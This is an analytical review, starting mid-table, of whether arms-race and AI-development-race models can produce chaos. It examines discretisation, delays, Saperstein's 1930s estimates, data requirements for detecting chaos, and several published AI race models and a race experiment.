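| 21.6 | 1.000 | 0.444 |

The stepwise effort never settles and varies irregularly between about 0.35 and 1.27. Both columns use the same growth rate and limit, so all the chaos comes from updating in steps.

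Krivine, Lesne and Treiner (2004), in *From discrete to continuous dynamics and back*, explain this case with a thermostat. If a heater takes longer to deliver its heat than the room takes to change temperature, the heat arrives at the wrong moment and the room swings between too hot and too cold. The natural time scale of the race is 1/g, one year in the example, and the model becomes unstable when the time step is more than twice that long.

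A shorter step does not always remove the chaos. *Euler's Discretization Revisited* (Maeda, 1995) gives an example of a differential equation whose stepwise version is chaotic however small the step. The method of stepping matters too. *Dynamics in numerics* compares the method above with one that multiplies x by an exponential, which for our equation gives x(t + h) = x(t)·e^(gh(1 − x(t))). At gh = 2.6 the method above gives chaos, while the exponential one gives a cycle that repeats every four steps. Similar differences appear in game theory. Replicator dynamics is a standard continuous model in which strategies that do better than average gain users. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) examines three stepwise models that underlie it, whose long-run behaviour ranges from convergence to chaos.

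The chaos in Saperstein's model can disappear under a change that most treasurers would consider realistic. In his equations, a country moves straight to the spending share that its rival's last budget calls for. If contracts and salaries commit part of its budget, it might instead move only part of the way each year. For equal rivals that start with the same share, even in his most reactive case (a = 1), the chaos disappears if each moves less than about 86% of the way, and spending settles at a steady level if each moves less than two thirds of the way.

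### When the jumps are real

A good defense of the chaotic models is that governments and companies do act in jumps. Parliaments vote on budgets once a year. An AI developer commits computing power to a training run that lasts for months, then releases a model on a particular day. A differential equation only approximates such stepwise processes. Krivine and colleagues note in their discussion that a badly chosen step can create spurious chaos, but that replacing a stepwise process with a continuous equation can also suppress real chaos.

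The answer works only if effort can jump far enough between decisions. While effort is small, each step multiplies it by 1 + gh. The race fails to settle only if this factor exceeds 3, and it becomes chaotic only above about 3.6. The faster effort grows when nothing holds it back, the shorter the step needed to reach these thresholds.

| Unchecked growth | g per year | Settles if decisions are closer together than | Chaos begins when they are about this far apart |
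|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.095 | 21 years | 27 years |
| Doubling every year | 0.69 | 2.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Tenfold every year | 2.30 | 10 months | 13 months |

Ordinary military budgets grow far too slowly to reach the threshold for chaos. A yearly time step would produce chaos only if an effort was growing about tenfold a year or faster and was already nearing its limit. The choice of time step therefore matters more in forecasts of explosive AI-driven growth than in histories of arms budgets, because more would change between one yearly decision and the next.

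But the stepwise equation assumes that nobody corrects course between steps. In practice, finance ministries pass supplementary budgets, and a company can stop a training run early, shrink an order for chips or rent out capacity it no longer wants. If effort changes continuously and outsiders see it only once a year, the yearly figures follow the exact solution and settle, however far apart the observations are. So the release of AI models in steps is, on its own, weak evidence for the stepwise equation. Companies would also have to set their effort in steps and then leave it alone, which they probably don't do for most of their spending. Data centres are the most likely exception, since a company decides on them rarely and takes a year or more to build them.

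### Two variables are not enough

A theorem by the mathematicians Henri Poincaré and Ivar Bendixson gives a second reason to suspect the models. If two quantities change continuously under fixed rules and their path stays within bounds, the path must approach a resting point, a repeating loop, or a closed chain of resting points joined by other paths, so it can't be chaotic.

The reason is geometrical. On a graph with one side's effort on each axis, the state of the race is a point and its history is a path. The model's rules give every point exactly one direction of travel, so two paths can never cross. As Krivine and colleagues put it, the paths act as boundaries for one another. Chaos has to pull neighbouring paths apart and then fold them back into the same region, which is impossible on a flat page without a crossing. With a third dimension, one sheet of paths can pass above another.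 With only one variable, even a cycle is impossible, because the state would have to move in both directions through the same point.

We can turn Saperstein's map into a pair of continuous equations and see what becomes of it. Let each side move steadily towards the share that the map would have it jump to:

dx/dt = 4a·y·(1 − y) − x

dy/dt = 4b·x·(1 − x) − y

The theorem rules out chaos here, and a short argument rules out cycles as well. The terms −x and −y make any patch of starting points shrink in area at a constant rate. If the race had a repeating loop, paths that began inside the loop could never get out, and between them they would have to go on filling it, so its area could not shrink. Hence every race of this kind settles, for all values of a and b. With a = b = 1, where the map is at its most chaotic, the continuous race ends with one side at about 35% and the other at 90%, and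 the side that starts ahead stays ahead. (If they start exactly level, both end at 75%.)

This strongly supports the artefact reply for Saperstein's model, but the theorem covers only systems with two variables, no delay and no outside forcing. An election calendar that raises and lowers hostility every four years is outside forcing, because it makes the rules depend on the date, so time acts as a third variable. A model that tracks both the spending and the accumulated stock of each of two rivals has four variables, and hardly anybody thinks the AI race has only two participants.

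Saperstein's *Complexity, Chaos, and National Security Policy* reports that, in a nonlinear Richardson model, a three-nation race was stable over a smaller range of conditions than a two-nation race. This agrees with the view of many political scientists that a world of three powers is less stable than a world of two. The result concerns instability, which is not the same as chaos. Adding a third rival removes the guarantee against chaos but doesn't by itself make the race chaotic.

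In the most commonly imagined kind of race, each participant's effort only ever pushes the others' efforts up. The mathematician Morris Hirsch proved in the 1980s that if all the participants in such a race are linked, almost every bounded path of a continuous model settles, however many participants there are. AI companies that all answer more spending with more spending will therefore almost always either escalate without limit or settle. For a continuous-time race to be chaotic, it needs at least three variables and a participant who responds to a rival's increase by cutting back.

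### What a delay adds

The theorem no longer rules out chaos, even between only two rivals, if they react with a delay. If each side reacts to the situation of two years ago, today's levels aren't enough to work out what comes next. We need the levels at every moment of the past two years, which is in effect an unlimited number of variables.

Faria and Martynyuk have the fullest recent analysis of a Richardson race with delay. In its basic form, with τ for the delay, their model is

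dx/dt = k·y(t − τ) − a·x(t − τ) + constant hostility

dy/dt = l·x(t − τ) − b·y(t − τ) + constant hostility

The balance is stable if and only if two conditions hold. Restraint must outweigh fear, ab > kl, as in Richardson's original. And the delay must be shorter than

τ₋ = π·[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

For equal rivals, where a = b and k = l, the limit reduces to π/(2(a + k)). With the earlier values of a = 0.5 and k = 0.3, it is 1.96 years. If every response became ten times as strong, as it might between companies that watch each other week by week, the limit would fall to about ten weeks, and the race would stay steady only if its participants learned and acted within that time.

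Greater self-restraint shortens the permitted delay too, which is odd. Raising a from 0.5 to 1 cuts the limit from 1.96 years to 1.21. The explanation is that the model delays each country's reaction to its own arsenal as well as to its rival's, and a strong correction based on old figures overshoots. Suppose that each side instead responds at once to its own level and late only to its rival's. Then any disturbance that changes at a rate λ has to satisfy

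(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl·e^(−2λτ)

If a disturbance did not die away, the left side would be at least ab in size and the right side at most kl. This is impossible when ab exceeds kl, so every disturbance dies away and the balance is stable for any delay.

So the instability depends on a modelling choice, and which choice is better depends on the race being modelled. A government knows what it spent last month, but ships and missiles it ordered years ago keep arriving after it has decided it has enough. The same is true of chips and data centres. Where orders take years to fill, a side's response to its own level is delayed, and Faria and Martynyuk's version describes the race more accurately.

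Beyond the threshold, the race cycles. At the threshold itself, the period is exactly four times the delay, so a two-year delay gives a cycle of about eight years. In the linear equations, the swings then grow without limit. Faria and Martynyuk let hostility, which they connect with propaganda, vary with the size of the arsenals. If hostility grows more slowly once arsenals are large, because a population tires of hatred, the race settles into a stable cycle of build-up, fatigue, détente and renewed fear. If hostility grows at an increasing rate, the cycle is unstable, and a large enough accident sends the race towards open-ended escalation.

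They describe the stable cycle as "controlled chaos", and write of the "fractal nature" of the instability at longer delays, where further thresholds add new rhythms. But a stable cycle is not chaotic. It is one of the most forecastable outcomes of a race, and they also call that world "predictably unstable". They prove that cycles exist but do not compute a Lyapunov exponent. In one of their numerical examples, two rhythms begin at the same delay (3.14 time units, compared with 0.63 for the first loss of stability), a case they set aside because their theorem doesn't cover it.

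Delay does produce chaos when the response also changes direction. In 1977 Michael Mackey and Leon Glass published a single equation for the number of white blood cells, and it is chaotic for this reason. Production of new cells rises and then falls as the count goes up, and the new cells arrive late. Tomochi and Kono's arms race model became more chaotic when responses slowed, which suggests that something similar can happen between states. That would depend on whether real rivals' responses also change direction.

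### Does anyone spend less when the rival gets stronger?

Saperstein's map needs the falling half of its curve to produce chaos. Suppose that each side's next budget depends only on its rival's last one and always rises with it. Then a country's budget two years from now is a rising function of its budget today. If it is higher after two years, it will be higher again after four, and if it is lower, it will keep falling. Since it must stay within fixed limits, it settles, either at one level or into alternating between two. The same reasoning applies if both responses always fall. If one always rises and the other always falls, the race can at most settle into a repeating four-year pattern. In models of this type, chaos requires at least one side's response to change direction.

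For equal rivals in Saperstein's map, chaos begins only when a country near equilibrium cuts its own spending by almost 1.6 points for each extra point its rival spends. Nobody has described a government that behaves like this year after year.

Saperstein's justification for the nonlinear response in his model is too weak. In a note to his chapter, he says that an opponent's stocks can become "saturated" and hence less dangerous. That is a good reason for a response to level off, since a country that already faces enough warheads to destroy it has little cause to react to more. But a response that levels off never falls, so by the argument above it can't generate chaos. China's small nuclear force also looks like a flat response.

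The economics of contests gives a better reason for the response to fall. In a model that goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, two rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth 100 to each, the most profitable effort against a rival who spends y is √(100y) − y. That is 16 against a rival who spends 4, 25 against 25, 16 against 64, and nothing against 100. The response rises and then falls because it makes sense to give up when a rival is far ahead, so we don't need to assume that anybody is irrational.

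A contest between AI companies would not necessarily be chaotic. When the rivals are evenly matched, each spends 25 at the balance, which is the peak of the reaction curve. Near the peak, small changes by one side provoke almost no reaction from the other, so the race settles almost at once. The balance becomes unstable only when one side values the prize about 5.8 times as highly as the other, and cycles and chaos appear just above that ratio. Such mismatches exist, but they aren't the races most people worry about.

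Some AI developers have cut back in the face of stronger rivals. In 2024 the start-ups Adept and Character.AI reduced their work on training large models of their own, and their founders left for Amazon and Google. Investors can also force a company that falls behind to cut back. But these exits differ from the falling half of Saperstein's curve, because the chaos in the map depends on a country cutting its spending to almost nothing and then coming back in force a year or two later. A company that has lost its researchers and funding usually stays out, which leaves fewer participants in the race. States are more likely to come back, because their security fears persist. The leading developers are ordinarily assumed to respond to a rival's advance with more effort, which would make the danger runaway growth rather than chaos, but no one has measured the response curve.

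### What happened when Saperstein used real figures

Faber and Koppelaar report that Saperstein applied his map to the military spending of France, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union on one side and Germany and Italy on the other, over two-year periods between 1934 and 1937. This gave six pairs of opposing countries and twelve equations, one for each country's response to the other in each pair. Ten of the equations fell in the regime where spending settles. The Soviet response to Germany fell in the chaotic regime, and the Soviet response to Italy fell in the regime where spending alternates between two levels.

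He estimated each equation from two observations. That is enough to produce a number and too little to test anything. Each equation has one parameter, so a rival's share in one year and a country's own share in the next already determine it exactly:

a = x(next year) / [4·y(this year)·(1 − y(this year))]

Any two budgets yield a value of a, even if neither country was reacting to the other, and no data remain to test whether the curve fits. The value is also sensitive to small errors in the budget figures. Suppose a country spends 17% of its resources on arms after a rival has spent 5%. Then a is 0.895, just inside the chaotic regime. If the rival actually spent 7%, a is 0.65 and the race settles. Estimates of secret rearmament in the 1930s could easily be off by two percentage points.

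The high value in the Soviet equation also doesn't show that the race between the Soviet Union and Germany was chaotic. Whether a race is chaotic depends on both countries' parameters, and Germany's response to the Soviet Union was in the settling range.

Faber and Koppelaar conclude that the reliability of the estimates "tends to zero", and that two cases out of twelve are poor support for the idea that war breaks out when a race becomes unpredictable. The dates make that support look even weaker. Britain and France went to war with Germany in 1939 although all their equations were in the settling regime. The Soviet Union, the only country with equations outside that regime, signed a non-aggression pact with Germany that year and did not go to war with it until 1941.

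They also object, more broadly, that the link between arms races and war was unsettled. A 1979 study had found that serious disputes were more likely to become wars when an arms race preceded them, but a 1981 study disputed this and found the opposite influence. Saperstein's theory runs from chaos through arms races to war, so it depends on both links, and he had not tested either of them.

They also distinguish external validity, which concerns whether a chaotic process really generated the data, from internal validity, which concerns whether the fitted equations support a particular explanation. Even a perfect fit would not establish internal validity. If a country's spending rises with its rival's, it may be trying to dominate the rival or trying to avoid domination, and Richardson's equations fit both. Similarly, two AI companies could have identical spending records, but one racing out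 of fear might accept a verified agreement to slow down, while one racing to dominate the market would probably look for a way round it.

Faber and Koppelaar want social scientists to find better theories before they fit any more chaotic models. This is sensible, but it doesn't quite establish that the chaos is an artefact of the models. Two observations per equation are as worthless for the ten cases that settle as for the other two. Neither Saperstein nor his critics showed whether the races of the 1930s were chaotic.

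### Why chaos is hard to find in a short record

Data from a map like Saperstein's can look random even though plotting each year's value against the next puts every point exactly on the parabola. Krivine and colleagues note that when a = 1, if we label each year H when spending is above half of resources and L when it is below, the sequence has the same statistics as coin tosses. Anyone who looked only for correlations between one year and the next would conclude that the data were pure noise.

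Faber and Koppelaar point out that real data also contain random shocks and measurement errors, which scatter the points around the curve and make it hard to tell a noisy nonlinear process from a noisy linear one. They suggest fitting the nonlinear model and running it from two slightly different starting values. If the two forecasts run parallel, the process is stable and a linear model might work as well. If they diverge, chaos may be present. The test is only as reliable as the fitted curve, which small errors distort badly. Where the parabola is steepest, at a = 1, an error of 5 points in this year's figure moves next year's by almost 20.

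Arms data are especially poor for testing the parabola because, outside total war, countries spend a small share of their resources on weapons, and at small shares the parabola is nearly straight. With a = 0.9 and rival spending between 2% and 10%, the curve differs from a straight line by at most about 0.6 percentage points, which is too little to detect in any realistic budget series. There are no observations on the falling half of the curve.

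Measuring the Lyapunov exponent directly is no easier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that for some physical systems it may be impossible. It also warns against simple tests that find some exponential growth in noisy data and conclude that the system is chaotic. Almost every AI series would produce a false positive on such a test, because most of them grow exponentially anyway. Growth also makes the exponent harder to measure. To see how fast neighbouring paths separate, a researcher has to find times when the system came back close to an earlier state and compare what followed, but a series that only climbs never comes back. An analyst would have to use a quantity that can return to earlier values, such as the share of revenue that a company spends on its next model, and few companies publish that.

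In 1985, Alan Wolf and three colleagues published a widely used method for estimating the Lyapunov exponent from data. They suggested that it needs between 10^D and 30^D data points, where D is the dimension of the set on which the system moves. With clean data, that means 10 to 30 points for a one-variable map and roughly 115 to 1,100 for Lorenz's three-equation weather model, where D is about 2.06.

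| Record | Observations |
|---|---|
| Saperstein's estimates for the 1930s | 2 per equation |
| Yearly military budgets, 1949 to 1989 | About 40 |
| Quarterly company accounts since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 | About 15 |
| Changes in the leading AI model since then, at one every seven weeks | Fewer than 30 |
| Needed for a one-variable map without noise | 10 to 30 |
| Needed for a system like Lorenz's without noise | About 115 to 1,100 |

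The AI records might be just long enough to recognise a one-variable map if they contained no noise, but they are very noisy. The AI race involves several companies, a few governments and a delay, so it would need a record many times longer. Companies have better data than outsiders, and weekly figures on how a firm divides its computing power would give about 200 points since late 2022. But each firm has those figures only for itself, and a model of the race needs them for its rivals too.

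Chaos has hardly been easier to find in military history. Tagarev, a Bulgarian officer, observed that earlier researchers had looked for chaos in war games and used it to describe friction in battle, but had not looked for it in data from past wars. He set out to apply the available tests.

Chaos also occurs in physical systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that flowing fluids, chemical reactions and lasers go through the same sequence of period doublings as the logistic map, and the gaps between doublings shrink by nearly the same factor (about 4.67), even though nothing in their physics resembles the map. It also describes a pendulum that engineers can build to the parameters at which its equation is chaotic. The real pendulum behaves chaotically until the motor and bearings warm up, which changes the friction and driving frequency and ends the chaos.

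A race's parameters drift much more than that. Governments change, investors lose patience and new rivals arrive, and any of these can alter how strongly one side responds to another within a few steps. A race might therefore pass through a chaotic spell too short for anybody to identify, and the forecaster would see only some bad years. If a developer repeatedly cut its spending as a rival pulled ahead and raised it again as the rival slowed down, that would be better evidence than an exponent. Annual accounts could show this pattern within a decade.

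## Do the models built for AI races behave chaotically?

Our search found no AI race model that anyone has shown to be chaotic. This is weak evidence, because a search can miss things and hardly any of the people who built these models were looking for chaos. The equations are better evidence, because most of the published models can't be chaotic whatever numbers go into them. We can check this by hand in several cases.

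### Races played once

The best-known AI race model is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

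Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e to stay ahead. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 80%, and if the teams are tied, disaster is certain.

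An analyst who misjudges the lead by 0.01 therefore misjudges the chance of disaster by two percentage points. The error can't grow, because each team decides once and the game is over. Chaos describes how a system changes over time, so this one-step model can't be chaotic.

The same is true of a recent model of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, have two states choose once between pausing and racing. A pause means maximum safety (s = 1). A race means s = 0.85, or a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. State i expects

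P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the safety levels of the state and its rival. C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (winner takes all). The chance of winning depends on the capability gap Δ and on technological uncertainty σ. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ = 0.1.

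Armstrong and his co-authors made a disaster no worse than getting nothing. Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1, so a state can fear catastrophe more than it wants victory. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Racing is the only stable outcome if C is below | Pausing is the only stable outcome if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
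| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so both outcomes are stable. A capability gap can change this. When W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, equal states fall in this middle zone, but if one has a lead that gives it an 88% chance of winning, it pauses and the laggard races.

The thresholds change a lot with σ, which nobody can measure. At C = 3, equal states are certain to pause if σ is 0.2 but may or may not pause if σ is 0.1. But this is uncertainty about a parameter, and it would be just as large in a model that could not be chaotic. Roussel and colleagues vary the gap, the winner's advantage and the uncertainty, and leave a version with successive moves to future work. They expect that a state in that version would pause until extra safety was worth less to it than getting ahead of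 its rival.

Adding time to a one-shot game requires a rule for how the players change their minds between rounds. Stepwise versions of the standard rule in evolutionary game theory range from convergence to chaos, so a modeller could probably make the moratorium game chaotic by choosing the right rule. We would learn something about the rule from this, but very little about superintelligence. The same could be done with *Racing to the Precipice* and a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn on the AGI race, since *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes both as static games in which players decide once and for all.

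### Two blocs and the gap between them

A model from RAND does have time in it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when an early lead in AGI fades and when it feeds on itself until the follower can no longer catch up. The players are two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The state variables are the gaps between them in technology (x), in how widely they have deployed AI (z) and in computing hardware (h), all in logarithms:

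dx/dt = c₁x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = c₂z + ρx − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = c₃h + μy

Here y is the income gap, which rises with x and with whichever of z and h is smaller. The three c's are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks by itself. Sytsma writes them as λ, which stands for the Lyapunov exponent in the sections above. β measures how much using AI improves a bloc's technology, ρ how much deployment speeds up as technology improves, and μ how much extra income goes into hardware. The min and max terms mean that a bloc can't run more AI than its hardware allows. At the start the leader also gets a temporary push in all three gaps, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. If investment responds slowly to productivity, the gap in capital becomes a fourth state variable.

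When hardware is plentiful, the first two equations have the same form as Richardson's, with the cross-effects β and ρ in place of mutual fear and −c₁ and −c₂ in place of restraint. The gaps close if c₁ + c₂ is negative and c₁c₂ is greater than βρ, and otherwise they grow exponentially. The second condition corresponds to Richardson's ab > kl. So if the loop between using AI and improving it is strong enough, the leader can keep pulling ahead of the follower even if technology leaks to the follower quite fast.

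Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs, and in about half the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. These shares depend heavily on the ranges. The growth rate of the technology gap, c₁, could fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, and a positive c₁ makes the gaps diverge whatever the other parameters are. Five eighths of the runs were therefore bound to diverge, and they produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

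The upper end of 0.50 rests on estimates of how much automated AI research could speed up software progress. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress counts towards the gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after ideas spread. If the leader kept only a tenth, the upper end would be about 0.21 and about two fifths of the draws would be positive.

The report tests sensitivity to parameters and definitions, but not to small differences in the starting gaps, and Sytsma reports no Lyapunov exponent. Changing each illustrative scenario's parameters by 20% in either direction left the type of outcome the same in at least 80 of 81 simulations. Lowering the threshold from hundredfold to fiftyfold changed the results by about one percentage point.

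The model is linear except where min and max put a kink in it, but systems of this kind with three variables can be chaotic. Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit from the 1980s, is a well-known example. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem doesn't apply either, since the model has three or four variables. However, two features of these equations rule out chaos.

A wider gap in one variable never slows the growth of another, so a run that starts ahead of a second run in every variable stays ahead. Multiplying all the gaps by 1.01 also multiplies every rate of change by 1.01, even with the kink, so a run that starts with gaps 1% wider stays exactly 1% wider. A run whose starting gaps are all within 1% of the true ones therefore stays between a run that is 1% too low and one that is 1% too high. The largest percentage error in the gaps never grows, either during the temporary push or after it. Because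 the gaps are logarithms, a 1% error when the leader's income is a hundred times the follower's means a forecast of between 95 and 105 times.

Errors in the parameters matter far more. Suppose the leader's technology starts 10% better than the follower's (a gap of about 0.095 in logarithms) and there are no other feedbacks. After twenty years, the leader's technology is about twice as good as the follower's if c₁ = 0.1, and about 180 times as good if c₁ = 0.2. The forecast gets the direction right in both cases, but its estimate of the size of the lead is useless.

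Near the boundary between closing and growing gaps, small differences in the parameters matter more in the long run than in the short run. Let c₁ and c₂ both be −0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.19, the gaps close, and if they are both 0.21, the gaps grow forever. After twenty years, a gap that started equal in both variables has shrunk to 82% of its original size in the first case and grown to 122% in the second. Putting the race on the wrong side of the boundary would therefore cause only a minor error in a forecast for the 2030s, but a serious one in a forecast for 2100.

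Sytsma notes that followers might catch up faster when they are further behind. The gap would then settle at a very large size instead of growing without limit. By Hirsch's theorem, this wouldn't lead to chaos either, because wider gaps still reinforce one another.

In part of the report, the follower adopts a package of countermeasures once the leader's income passes five times its own. The medium version, which restricts the leader's access to computing hardware and slows its scaling, prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the cases without self-improving AI but only 6% of the cases with it. The follower adopts the package once and never revises it, so there is no back-and-forth that could produce chaos.

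Suppose instead that the follower sets its countermeasures in proportion to the gap. Let the technology gap grow at 0.5 a year when nobody opposes it, the top of Sytsma's range, and let K be the gap at which the countermeasures exactly cancel this growth. If the follower adjusts continuously, the gap settles at K. If it reviews its policy only every h years and holds it fixed in between, the gap follows

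x(t + h) = x(t)·e^(0.5h(1 − x(t)/K))

The model settles when the time between reviews, h, is less than four years and becomes chaotic when h passes about 5.4 years. At that point a small gap would grow fifteenfold between reviews, which a government would be very unlikely to allow. Faster growth lowers the threshold, so if the gap doubled every year, reviews every four years would be enough for chaos. The chaos comes from the rigid timetable and would disappear if the follower could act between reviews.

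### A pacing deal between two firms

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms in continuous time. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so capability can stop growing but can't fall. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can increase with the distance above the threshold.

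Before any disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two firms' capabilities. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Development costs the firms nothing.

An example with round numbers and a constant disaster risk shows how the result works. Each firm discounts the future at 30% a year. Racing raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, so profits grow at 10% a year if both race. Safety advances at half the speed of racing, so if both firms pace themselves along the safety threshold, profits grow at 5% a year and there is no disaster risk. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profits. Racing with a yearly disaster risk of λ is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + λ). The two are equal when λ is 5%.

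So when the disaster risk that pacing avoids is below 5%, both firms prefer to race, and no pacing deal can last. Above 5%, both would rather pace, but they may still race. A firm slightly ahead that slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing gives up 10% a year of profit growth, so slowing is worthwhile only if it avoids a disaster risk above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, both firms racing and both firms pacing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by switching alone. Above 10%, both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium.

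In the general case, the paper's cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, with the risk averaged into a single "effective hazard". The paper also finds that faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. In one example inside the middle zone, a leader facing a rival committed to racing earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing from the start, so it races.

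Adding a lag means that a firm's internal model becomes public, and starts to earn money and create risk, only after a delay L. If each firm paces until it sees its rival break the deal and then races forever, a firm that cheats can race unseen for a time L and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. With the same round numbers, the longest lag at which a pacing deal can hold is as follows.

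| Disaster risk per year above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | About 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

A firm could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, see its internal models. Whether that matters depends on the disaster risk, which nobody can estimate to within a percentage point. In this model, secrecy for a year or two is harmless if the risk is 9% but ruins the deal if it is 6%.

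In the Richardson race a delay made spending swing around the balance, but here it produces no swings. The firms threaten to race forever if the deal breaks down, so each can change course only once. The delay determines whether the deal survives, and if it doesn't, the firms go straight to permanent racing.

The equations can't produce chaos under either of the paper's two main strategies. The model has three state variables (two capabilities and the safety threshold), but the firms' behavior depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold and how far the follower is behind the leader. If both firms always race, the gap between them never changes and the leader's distance above the threshold only grows. Under the pacing strategy, the follower races whenever it is behind, so the gap can close but never widen. Once the firms are level, they either pace along the threshold or race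 forever. Every run therefore ends in one of a few simple patterns.

This argument doesn't cover strategies that depend on the whole history of play. The paper shows that sufficiently patient firms can do better than constant pacing by taking turns at risky development. In principle, firms could agree on an irregular or even chaotic schedule of turns and enforce it with the threat of a race. But the firms would have to know the schedule to follow it, so a forecaster could know it too.

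The model has a form of unpredictability that, unlike chaos, would remain even with perfect measurements. In the middle zone, a forecaster who knew every capability, every parameter and the exact state of safety research still couldn't tell whether the firms would race or pace, because either would be consistent with those facts. Even the firms' strategies may not determine what happens. Suppose that both firms race except when their capability exactly equals the safety threshold, where they pace. Once they reach the threshold, they could either pace along it forever or race straight through, because a decision that applies for only an instant has no effect on capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* resolves this by assuming that firms value a strategy by the best path it allows.

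### Attackers, defenders and Richardson's heirs

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race*, the Richardson-inspired 2024 preprint, has not been peer reviewed. Whether it can behave chaotically depends on what it adds to Richardson's equations. A delay, a response that changes direction or a yearly time step could each be enough to produce chaos under the conditions already described.

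Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a different kind of race, between an attacker and a defender of the financial system who both use AI agents. The two sides' capabilities are state variables that develop together. The defender can spend on detection or prevention. Detection loses value as the attacker improves, so the defender must keep restoring it. Prevention, such as removing a dangerous function from a system, works against an attacker of any capability. Nagaraj and Lee find that the attacker's advantage in the worst events compounds over time, and that faster progress in AI makes structural prevention matter more. They describe all their numbers as illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem.

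A widening advantage for one side is runaway behaviour, not chaos. If only the two capabilities interact, and they change continuously under fixed rules, the race can't be chaotic. A third quantity that fed back on both, such as a stock of protective measures that the defender has to rebuild, would remove that guarantee.

Elsewhere in the monograph, the unpredictability comes from chance. One chapter describes failures that arrive at random and make further failures more likely, as one compromised AI agent may compromise the next. The key quantity is the average number of further failures that each failure triggers directly. If it is 0.5, a cascade contains two failures on average, including the first, and if it is 0.9, ten. At one or above, a cascade can go on without end. The arithmetic is the same as for Richardson's kl/ab, but here even an exact measurement of the starting point would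 not give the date of the next failure, so a forecaster can only estimate the rate.

### What people do in a race

All of these models make assumptions about how rivals respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported what people actually did. They recruited 338 participants online, paired them and told each to play a company developing a technology against another company.

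In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward one step and Unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe also paid better in the round itself:

| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved further won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

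In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. Two players who always choose Unsafe earn 68 each before setbacks. After setbacks, they average 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Mutual safety is clearly better in the two riskier groups, but it is fragile, because a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 60%, that choice adds a setback risk of less than 7%.

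Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analyses afterwards.

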